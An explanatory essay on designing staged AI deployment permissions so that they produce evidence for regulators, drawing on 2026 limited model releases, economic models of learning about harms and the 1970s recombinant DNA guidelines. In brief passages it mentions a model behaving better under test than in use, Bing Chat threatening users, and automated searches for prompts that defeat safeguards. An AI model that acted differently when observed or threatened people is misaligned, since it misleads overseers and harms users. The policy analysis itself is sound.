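# Designing staged AI deployment permissions that produce evidence for later rules

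## What a staged permission is and how it can cut off evidence

A staged permission is an authorisation that widens access to a product in stages, each subject to conditions. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. A company tests a new medicine on small groups of volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, before asking to sell it. Governments and developers now apply the same idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each stage has its own users, uses, duties and end point. Staging is meant to let officials observe the product among a few people before it is widely available, then use what they learn to write rules for everyone. A badly designed stage defeats this purpose, because conditions that prevent harm can also prevent officials from collecting evidence.

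### Thirteen days with twenty customers

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released a family of models called GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It wanted a public release but limited the launch at the US government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use Sol, the strongest model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). During this limited release, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, evaluated Sol. On 9 July, the administration approved general release, Quartz (2026) reported.

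OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether its safeguards held misuse down and whether legitimate users could still get their normal work done. Officials could have judged the effect on normal work fairly well from those thirteen days of use by twenty trusted organisations, since a company that defends networks soon notices when a filter refuses to help it. They could have learned almost nothing about misuse, because the selection kept out nearly everybody likely to attempt it. Evidence on misuse had to come from testing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single graphics processor to search automatically for prompts that would defeat the safeguards in many situations at once, and it had outside experts keep attacking the system during the preview.

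Two kinds of learning were therefore happening at once. Laboratory learning means discovering harms by testing a product without releasing it. Learning in use means discovering harms from real use, so more use gives more evidence. A limited stage adds to learning in use only to the extent that its users and their tasks resemble those of general release.

Access can also be staged by type of customer. OpenAI released its later model GPT-6 Astra to businesses first (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It was the company's first model to cross OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Anthropic, a rival developer, offers its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general public gets the same underlying model under another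 name, Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Releasing a model only to vetted users or organisations is usually called trusted access. It is part of a staged permission only if somebody has said what would widen it.

### The neighbouring instruments

Most debate about permissions for frontier AI starts from approval regulation, the system that governs medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it by the regulator's power to require tests before a firm takes a further step, such as selling the product, and its power to use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many rules include only one of these powers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but gave officials no power to block release. Officials can refuse many ordinary business licences but don't require applicants to run experiments.

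The United States introduced drug approval gradually. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove medicines only after they were on the market, although vaccines had needed something like prior approval since 1902. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that a drug works. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for a similar regime for AI, lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the head of the research organisation RAND, Jason Matheny, and the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley among those who called for licensing or approval of some kind.

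People often confuse a staged permission with three other instruments that share some of its features. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first scheme of that name in 2016. In experimental regulation, a government applies a rule for a limited time, or to part of a population, to measure its effects. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the classic case for this in 1969, when he urged governments to treat their reforms as experiments. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Parliaments had put end dates on single acts for centuries, but Colorado made them a general policy in 1976 by giving its regulatory agencies expiry dates. A review clause is milder, requiring an evaluation by a set date but leaving the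 rule in force whatever the evaluation finds.

A staged permission can combine all of these. A designer might run the early stage as a sandbox, admit some regions before others to measure the effect, and set an end date for the whole permission. The designer's aim is regulatory learning, in which the regulator gains evidence and uses it to change, keep or drop a rule.

### The evidence dilemma

Regulators of frontier AI need to learn because they must act on poor information. In November 2026, a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, described what they call the evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). A government that responds too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that delays may leave people exposed to serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*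 (2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, describes the dilemma in nearly the same words and explains that it arises because capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Singer and his colleagues see California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a partial way out, because it makes companies disclose how they manage risk, which provides information for later rules. The underlying approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government checks them, goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

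Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of internet governance, call the choice between misguided rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They argue that it wrongly assumes a government gets only one chance, since people can change the rules they make. But they concede that consensus is hard to win and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. That concession weakens much of their objection. Acting early does less harm if rules are easy to revise, and a staged permission can be read as an attempt to make revision easier by fixing in advance when everyone must look again.

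The danger of waiting is harder to dismiss, because later amendments cannot undo some harms. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour gradual learning, but they warn that the most severe risks, once they materialise, may create conditions that are hard to escape. Asking for proof first can also benefit industry by delaying regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the examples of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to obtain evidence.

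Waiting under a permission doesn't always produce evidence, though both halves of the dilemma assume it does. A regulator can wait a year with a product formally in use and learn nothing.

### How a permission cuts off evidence

A staged permission most clearly cuts off evidence when hardly anyone uses the product. Suppose a health regulator lets twelve hospitals try a model that suggests diagnoses, on condition that two senior doctors countersign every suggestion. The doctors find this slower than working without the model, and after a year the hospitals have used it only 40 times, with no serious error. If the model makes a serious error once in 500 uses, there would still be about a 92% chance of seeing none in 40 uses, so the regulator has learned almost nothing about how often such errors occur. Each condition seemed prudent by itself, but together they left too little use to learn from.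 Evidence can also be missing because the wrong people use the product, as happened with Sol's twenty customers and evidence about misuse.

Widespread use of a model provides little evidence about its effects when there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose thirty water companies get a model that finds flaws in their control software, and over the year they report 45 intrusions, up from 30 the year before. The model's findings may have leaked to attackers, or attackers may have got better everywhere, using other tools. The model may also have spotted intrusions that would once have gone unnoticed, in which case the rise is good news. To separate these explanations, the regulator needs a comparison group, meaning similar people, firms or places without the access or rule under study. Here that would be similar water companies without the model over the same year, with somebody independent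 counting the intrusions in both groups.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the regulator cannot get it. Say fifty banks use a model for a year, and the developer's logs record each attempt to make it write fraudulent messages. The permission requires the developer only to "monitor misuse". At the end of the year, the developer sends the regulator a letter stating that misuse was rare, and the regulator cannot tell how the developer counted it or what its filters missed. Government secrecy can have the same effect if a security agency tests the model but the officials who must write the general rule lack the clearance to read the results.

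Actual arrangements in 2026 have features of both kinds. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes how the US executive order of June directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August. Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it is preparing a system that monitors records held in the customer's own infrastructure. There are decent reasons for all this, since a public account of what a model can break into would help attackers, and customers have secrets of their own. Full publication is therefore the wrong remedy for many permissions. Instead, before access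 begins and while the firm still wants the permission, the designer has to settle who outside the firm may see which records.

A regulator can also have excellent data and not use them because no decision depends on them. Suppose a tutoring model is deployed in 200 schools, with a proper comparison group and monthly reports to the education ministry. The reports show that the model gives weaker pupils wrong explanations twice as often as it does stronger ones. But the permission never stated what error rate would delay the next stage, and the minister has already promised every school the model by September, so general release goes ahead on time. Nobody broke a rule, and the ministry gained evidence, but regulatory learning failed because the evidence wasn't used. A firm that knows no decision depends on its data also has little reason to collect them carefully.

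### Why a veto can also produce evidence

Approval regulation corrects that last fault by design, and this is the best reason to think that strict permissions need not deprive a regulator of evidence. Carpenter and Ezell start from the premise that the regulator is likely to want more proof before launch than the firm would. Suppose a firm would launch once it was 70 per cent confident that its product was safe, but the regulator requires 95 per cent. Only further tests can close the gap, so the firm pays for tests that it would otherwise have skipped. It also runs them the way the regulator prescribes, because other results may not count.

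The effect is stronger when a company expects to seek approval for future products. In medicine, the newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so a company with more drugs on the way wants a good reputation with the regulator because that can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. The regulator can write and enforce detailed rules about testing because it needs particular results to decide. Something similar happened during the review of Sol. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them, Quartz reported, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

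The argument rests largely on formal models that assume the regulator can see every test a firm runs. The same gap between standards can also discourage testing. If the next test costs more than approval is worth, the firm gives up, and there is neither testing nor use. In drug regulation, Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in healthy people, and Phases II and III check safety and effectiveness in patients. These trials are real use in small, carefully controlled amounts, so the drug system never had to choose between learning in the laboratory and learning from use. Tests that a developer runs entirely in-house give the regulator less evidence.

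### What approval regulation needs in order to work

Drug regulation also depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may not yet meet. First, it needs a stable product to approve. A molecule stays the same, so evidence from thousands of patients can be combined. Developers and customers keep altering AI models, by further training or by connecting them to other software, and each change can affect the risk. With Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, for example, an official who approved "the model" would have to specify which set of safeguards the approval covered. Second, drug regulation needs identifiable firms. Only a few companies currently build frontier models, but a much larger group of other firms puts those models into products, and these firms often know less about a model than its developer does.

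The regulator also has to be able to measure the danger. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, know roughly where to look for it, and see it often enough for ordinary statistics to apply. With AI, there are harms to which nobody can assign a probability and harms nobody has thought of. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can find only the weaknesses they think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial institutions went through before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. It can even be hard to establish that a test took place, because an AI developer can test in private and write nothing down, whereas every drug under study in the United States has a registered status.

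Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce its veto. Unapproved medicines are hard to sell on any scale because insurers and licensed doctors stand in the way, but an AI developer could train a model without announcing it or move to a country with lighter rules. The largest training runs, however, need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could report them to the regulator.

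Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI might not exist yet, but that regulation can help create them, as it did for medicines over most of a century. Their reservation about catastrophic risks still applies, because those risks may call for strict rules from the start. Yet in the summer of 2026 a government withheld general release, in effect a veto, while the framework for using that power was still unfinished.

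### The order of decisions

Someone designing a staged permission should first ask whether a first bad outcome could be contained or reversed. If not, limited use should wait and the learning has to happen in the laboratory. If so, the designer should write down the question the stage must answer, then use it to work out how many users the stage needs, how long it should run, and which results would open the next stage, repeat this one or end the permission. The comparison group has to be in place before access begins, because nobody can assemble one after everyone has the product. The designer should then decide who receives the data, how quickly, and with what power to ask for more, followed by which duties continue after general release and what the firm stands to lose if it neglects them. The expiry or review date should be set last, because it depends on when the data will be ready.

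## Deciding whether limited use should be permitted for what it teaches

The early stage of a permission exposes some people to a product that might harm them, partly so that officials can find out whether it does. That is worth doing only if officials learn something from its use that they would not learn by waiting. Economists have modeled this choice for AI and reached opposite recommendations, mainly because they assume different sources of evidence.

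### If evidence comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster damages every sector using the technology, and does more damage the more capable the technology has become. Only some of those sectors can then switch back.

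Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, so each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none is coming. In the model's numerical example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the model's updating rule, the probability falls to about 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and about 8 per cent after twenty. It falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. A sector that waits therefore loses some output but learns just as much, so it cannot get stuck waiting for evidence that only use would produce.

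Under that assumption, the best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors start and to add others as confidence grows. In the example, damages are between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay only slightly reduces the long-run value of a fast-growing technology. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so the exact number of years matters less than the finding that faster growth lengthens the wait.

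They also propose a policy that they call a regulatory sandbox, though it involves no supervised testing. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind does better than leaving firms alone, because firms ignore part of the harm they cause to others. But adoption in the permitted sectors produces no evidence for the sectors that must wait, because all the learning comes from the passage of time.

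Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it spreads widely. They concede that people might also learn from early use, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, but leave that case to future work.

### If evidence comes with use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that case with one regulator and two periods. In the first period, the regulator chooses x, the share of possible use to permit, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each unit of use brings a benefit b. If the product is harmful, each unit also causes damage d, which is larger than b, so a regulator who knew the product was harmful would stop it. The probability, before anyone uses the product, that it is harmful is µ. The discount factor δ is the weight the regulator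 gives to the second period relative to the first.

If the product is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light in the first period is equal to x. Full use always reveals it, and no use never does. When the first period passes without visible harm, the regulator lowers the probability from µ to

µ′ = µ(1 − x) / (1 − µx)

Suppose µ is 0.30. If a tenth of possible use passes without visible harm, the probability falls only to 0.28. It falls to about 0.18 after half of possible use and to zero after full use.

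Let b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. Without any learning, the product is worth permitting only if the benefit, b, exceeds the expected damage, µd, so µ must be below 0.20.

If use is informative and the regulator can withdraw the product completely, the limit rises. Full use in the first period is worth b − µd on average. With probability 1 − µ the product proves harmless, and the regulator gets b again in the second period. The total is

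b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 1.9 − 5.9µ

which is positive as long as µ is below about 0.32. At µ = 0.30 the regulator expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. But there is a 70 per cent chance of finding out that the product is safe, and that is worth 0.63, so permission pays overall. A regulator can rationally permit something that will probably do net harm at first, because it can act on what it learns.

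The calculation changes if use is irreversible, so that whatever share the regulator admits must carry on even after the harm comes to light. If the regulator plans to admit everyone after a clean first period, the expected value is

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first term is the value of admitting a share x now and everyone later, whatever happens. The second term is the value of being able to stop. It is zero when x is 0, because the regulator learns nothing, and when x is 1, because there is nobody left to keep out. At µ = 0.20, refusing the product and admitting everyone at once are both worth nothing, while admitting half is worth 0.18.

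The value is highest when x = [b − µd + δµ(d − b)] / [2δµ(d − b)], unless that is more than 1, in which case the regulator should admit everyone. In the example, the regulator should permit full use when µ is below about 0.12. Above that, the best share shrinks as µ rises, reaching about 0.41 at µ = 0.23. When µ is higher still, the regulator should refuse any release, because even the best partial release has a negative expected value.

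Gans also adds Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption to his own model, supposing that a laboratory has a fixed chance of finding the harm in the first period, no matter how little people use the product. If that chance is one half and use is irreversible, the regulator should admit everyone at once only when µ is below about 0.15. When µ is between 0.15 and 0.33, it should wait and admit everyone later if the laboratory finds nothing.

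| How the regulator learns | Admit everyone now | Admit some now | Admit nobody now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | µ below 0.20 | Never | µ above 0.20 |
| From use, which can be reversed | µ below 0.32 | Never | µ above 0.32 |
| From use, which cannot be reversed | µ below 0.12 | µ from 0.12 to 0.23 | µ above 0.23 |
| From a laboratory that finds half of harms, use irreversible | µ below 0.15 | Never | µ above 0.15 |

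Some formulas in the January 2024 draft contain errors and so give different numbers. For reversible use, the draft has d − δb at the bottom of the fraction where the payoff requires d + δb. The printed limit comes to 0.46, a point at which permission would lose about 0.8. The printed formula for the best share under irreversible use also has a wrong term. The draft's upper limit for partial use, below which a clean first period would justify admitting everyone, comes to 0.27. It leaves out the expected loss from the first period, and including that loss lowers the limit to 0.23. Gans's argument still holds after these corrections, and Gans (2025) reached the same general conclusions in the version published by the journal *Economic Policy*. The journal's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, makes the practical point that the case for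 a pause is a case for learning about harms during it.

### How quickly a few users reveal a harm

Gans's reversible case does not support small permission stages. At µ = 0.30, admitting a tenth of possible users produces an average loss of 0.05 and leaves the regulator too doubtful to continue. This happens because Gans assumes that the chance of seeing harm rises in proportion to use, which is too pessimistic for many harms. A tenth of a popular chatbot's possible users is many millions of people, and a common, serious fault would show up long before use reached that level.

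*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes instead that the first users teach the most, with each further user adding less, until some number of users makes the evidence certain. On that assumption, a limited test is worthwhile whenever a product looks too risky for full release, provided that the regulator can withdraw the product, the results might justify release and the test has no large fixed cost. In the worked example, if a twentieth of possible use were enough to reveal the harm for certain, the first period at µ = 0.30 would cost only 0.025, and the value of permission would rise from 0.13 to about 0.6. The regulator could permit such a stage even if it thought the product 80 per cent likely to be harmful. The size of a stage therefore needs its own calculation.

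Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why the regulator should limit the number of users instead of charging developers for harm. Developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic. A developer who thinks harm very unlikely expects to pay almost nothing in damages, so liability barely slows it. In their model, the best policy is a two-stage permission in which the regulator caps the number of users, looks at the evidence, and then approves the product or withdraws it. They assume, however, that the test results become public, which developers in 2026 don't always allow. As an example of a firm choosing a limited stage for itself, they cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026.

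### What the models leave out

In all three models, a regulator weighs expected gains against expected losses and can use what it has learned when the next period comes. Some AI harms might prevent that. The calculation still works for very large damage, and raising d from 5 to 500 lowers the limit for reversible use from 0.32 to about 0.004. But the decision then depends on whether the probability of catastrophe is 3 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that attitudes to risk and the form the damage takes could change their results considerably.

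The models also add everyone's gains and losses together, so a product that saves a million people an hour each and ruins a hundred of them may show a net benefit. A regulator who cares who gets hurt has to estimate µ and d separately for the exposed group and include members of that group in the stage, since otherwise the evidence won't cover them.

In Gans's model, signs of harm are never false alarms, but in practice they often are. If a harmless product has a one in five chance of setting off an alarm that gets it withdrawn, the value of the reversible release at µ = 0.30 falls from 0.13 to almost zero. This means that poor measurement can remove the whole case for learning in use.

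This analysis also leaves out rival countries. Gans points out that one country can learn from what happens in another, so each has a reason to let others go first, and the world as a whole learns too little. But a government that fears falling behind its rivals may instead cut a stage short before learning anything from it.

The largest omission is partial reversibility. Gans treats only the two extremes, but real products fall between them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, the only way it saw to comply in time. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the order on the ground that these models also help people defend themselves. Whatever the order's merits, the episode showed that a developer can switch off a model that runs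 on computers it controls. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because anybody can download and run it. Once such a model is released, policymakers may have no way to fix problems, according to an article in Lawfare.

That difference affects which model fits. In Gans's irreversible case, only the share the regulator admitted is permanent. But releasing open weights to a few people may mean releasing them to everyone, because any recipient can pass on a copy. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as a special case with no second decision. The regulator should then permit release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms on the evidence it already has, without counting what it might learn from use.

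Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo all the effects of using it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers may be unable to remove even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) sensibly concludes that governments should run more small experiments and work on making adoption easier to reverse. For example, a school that keeps its old way of setting and marking essays during a trial can go back to it.

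### Which questions use can answer

The choice between waiting and permitting limited use can differ for each question a model raises, so it is more useful to make that choice question by question than product by product.

Testers can usually find out what a model is capable of without giving it to customers. For example, they can have it attack a simulated network to learn whether it could break into a company's computers. A benchmark of cyber capabilities, like the classified one that the US government ordered in June, serves the same purpose. These tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often criminals would succeed against a company with a security team on duty. Still, releasing the model to find out whether it could attack a network would add danger and hardly any information.

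Gans thinks that laboratory results carry over when the thing tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as building materials do. They carry over badly when people change their behaviour in response. Dependence is one example. Guerreiro and colleagues cite experimental work suggesting that people who rely on a language model may remember less and engage less with what they are doing. An experiment can measure that immediate effect, but to learn whether people lose a skill after two years of daily reliance, researchers have to follow people who have relied on the model for that long.

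Effects on jobs take even more use to become visible. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI had grown 13 per cent less since 2022 than that of their peers in less exposed fields, while experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or gained, according to AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025). Other changes since 2022 may have hit the same occupations, so AI may not explain the whole gap. But neither a laboratory nor a stage with twenty firms could have produced this finding. A small stage can show whether those firms hire fewer juniors, but not whether the juniors find work elsewhere, which is what a labour ministry wants to know. For questions like this, the regulator has to either permit general release with good monitoring or go without an answer.

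Patterns of misuse also appear only once a model is in use. Testers can establish that a model writes convincing fraudulent messages, but not whether fraudsters will prefer it to their existing tools or whom they will target. Trusted access does not answer these questions, because vetting excludes the fraudsters. If the possible harm is moderate, a stage open to a limited number of ordinary customers, with close monitoring, may be the only way to find out.

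Limited use cannot safely answer some questions, such as whether a model gives a novice workable help with a biological weapon. The informative event would be the disaster itself, and its absence would be weak evidence that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and that the earlier successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings. For such questions, the designer has to rely on laboratory tests that safely measure part of the danger, such as whether a model gives correct answers about a harmless stand-in for a dangerous step. If those tests are not good enough yet, the permission should keep the function in question blocked while the rest of the product goes ahead.

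### Who should have to prove what

Sorting the questions still leaves open what to do until they are answered. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for going ahead. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which innovators must show that a product is harmless before they may offer it. He prefers "permissionless innovation", in which people may experiment by default and courts, product recalls and consumer law deal with harms afterwards. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the alternative a "mother, may I" approach.

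Thierer's best argument is about evidence. A rule that forbids trials until someone proves safety also forbids the trials that could prove it. Officials who try to list harms in advance will guard against some that never happen and miss others that only experience reveals. Mistaken rules also last, and Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated.

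He makes an exception for harms that are, for instance, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, and accepts strict precaution for autonomous weapons. But he says critics who want precaution must prove the risk by proper analysis, not just hypothesize it. That burden is reasonable for a harm that shows up in ordinary use, but critics may have no way to get such evidence for a catastrophe that nobody can safely observe. His reliance on remedies after the harm is also a weakness, because Guerreiro and colleagues note that courts may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, and that a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns.

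The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a different case against permissions in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023). They object to licences that would let only approved companies build the most advanced models, arguing that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that enforcement would get harder as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They think a threshold based on computing power would help for a few years at most.

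Licensing would also leave a handful of firms in control. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them, and a job applicant whom the model marks down may be rejected by every employer using it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather a wide range of academics, companies and non-profit organisations built and tested models. They later argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that reducing uncertainty should be a major goal of policy. Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), adds that limiting who has the technology is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas society can spread its defences widely.

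A staged permission usually restricts release but not training, so the enforcement argument only partly applies to it. The argument applies fully when people can already download a model of similar ability, because withholding the hosted model then prevents little harm and loses the evidence its use would produce. The argument about concentration is harder to answer, because a government that picks twenty trusted partners gets evidence from twenty similar organisations. Admitting independent researchers to the first stage would partly answer this objection and add little risk.

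Casper and colleagues argue against requiring evidence of harm before making any rule, because much of that evidence is held by companies that have reasons not to produce or share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because the documents might come out in court. A government that waits for evidence before it asks for records may therefore wait a long time, and the missing evidence will look like an absence of harm.

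"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates substantive rules, which cover what developers may do, from process rules, which cover how they go about it. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the evidence. The paper's 15 goals include registering models, independent risk assessments, prompt reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions it compared in February 2025, only the European Union fully required developers to monitor their models after release and report what they found. The paper acknowledges that such duties take developers time and might lead to stricter rules later, but argues that those rules would then rest on what officials had learned.

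A staged permission contains both kinds of rule, and the designer should justify them separately. The cap on users keeps a product from people who might benefit, so the designer should identify a plausible harm that the regulator could not reverse, or one that a few users would reveal in time to protect the rest. The duty to record errors and hand over the records needs much less justification, and it should stay in force even if the regulator lifts the cap early. Thierer's own position depends on this duty, since society cannot learn from errors that nobody recorded. If customers must wait for laboratory results, the permission should also name who will run the tests and by what date. Otherwise, the wait will produce no more learning than Gans predicts.

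## What early restrictions did to evidence about gene technology and AI models

In the 1970s, American biologists accepted strict safety rules for a new technique until somebody could measure its dangers, and the rules then slowed the experiment that was supposed to measure them. The episode is good support for the claim that restrictions prevent evidence from being gathered, but two later cases complicate that claim. When Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops, and when some AI models reached the European Union late, several other factors also reduced the evidence. In Britain, people collected evidence because of a restriction.

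### The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is a technique for taking a gene from one species and inserting it into the cells of another, often a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Scientists first reported it in 1972, and many used K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Because other strains live in the human gut, some scientists worried that K-12 might pick up genes from a tumour virus, escape and spread. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with provisional safety rules in February 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines.

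The NIH guidelines banned some experiments and set precautions for each kind they allowed. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that died in sunlight or needed nutrients scarce in nature. At first, only scientists with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and many companies complied voluntarily.

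Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, planned to test directly whether a harmless bacterium could carry a viral disease into an animal, which was the fear behind the rules. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. They wanted to put its complete DNA into K-12 bacteria, give the bacteria to mice, and see whether the mice became infected. Because polyoma is a tumour virus, they needed a P4 laboratory, and the NIH had to finish building one. In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* described two that were "almost ready", including a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus where experiments with tumour viruses were due to begin that summer.

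The polyoma experiment missed that date. In May 1977 Ferdinand Mack sued to stop it under a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their actions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Mack v. Califano* (1978), the parties agreed to suspend the case until the NIH had finished its environmental impact statement, which it did in October. On 23 February 1978 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Mack v. Califano* (1978), refused to block the experiment, which the NIH planned to run at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The Environmental Law Reporter noted that one of the judge's reasons was that an injunction would delay important scientific information.

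By then the guidelines were twenty months old. The lawsuit could account for up to nine of those months, and the need for a P4 laboratory accounts for much of the rest. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks." The admission carries some weight because he was generally proud of how his agency handled the affair.

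*Science* published the results in March 1979. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations, notably ones carrying two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The results were reassuring about one virus in one weakened host, but they could not show what would happen with, for example, a gene for a toxin.

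The NIH relaxed the rules before the results were published. In June 1977, specialists it had brought together at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Much of their case rested on what experts on infection already knew about the strain. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted those experts. Some of the missing evidence therefore existed in a neighbouring discipline before the restriction began.

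Even so, the relaxed rules took effect only on 2 January 1979, eighteen months after Falmouth. The NIH had promised to revise the guidelines often but had set no procedure for doing so, and Fredrickson described them as "practically frozen" for two and a half years. A draft revision appeared in September 1977, followed by a public hearing in December and meetings on viruses and plant diseases. A second draft in July 1978 drew 170 letters of comment, and another hearing took place in September. The final version included a procedure for changing the rules, and the NIH then revised them about every three months. The National Academies reported that most experiments could eventually go ahead at the lowest level of containment.

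According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, restrictions were eased in 1979 because no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm. That alone would have been a weak reason, because the containment might have prevented harm. Experience became better evidence as precautions were relaxed and research continued. By 1983, Talbot could cite millions of recombinant clones made in thousands of laboratories over ten years, with no demonstrated hazard.

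LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee that drafted the guidelines, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the rules had probably set the research back two or three years at most. He blamed the delay more on the lack of a revision process than on the strictness of the first version. His estimate is an informed judgement by somebody involved, but nobody could check it against a country without rules, because other industrialised countries adopted similar ones and relaxed them at about the same time.

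Without the guidelines, research would probably still have been restricted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted P3 and P4 work for six months while a panel of residents heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Critics elsewhere threatened to seek local bans if Washington did not act. Fredrickson published the guidelines before the environmental impact statement was ready partly because he thought national rules would leave scientists freer to experiment. He may well have been right, in which case the guidelines delayed some evidence but also made it possible to gather some that would otherwise have been lost.

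### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

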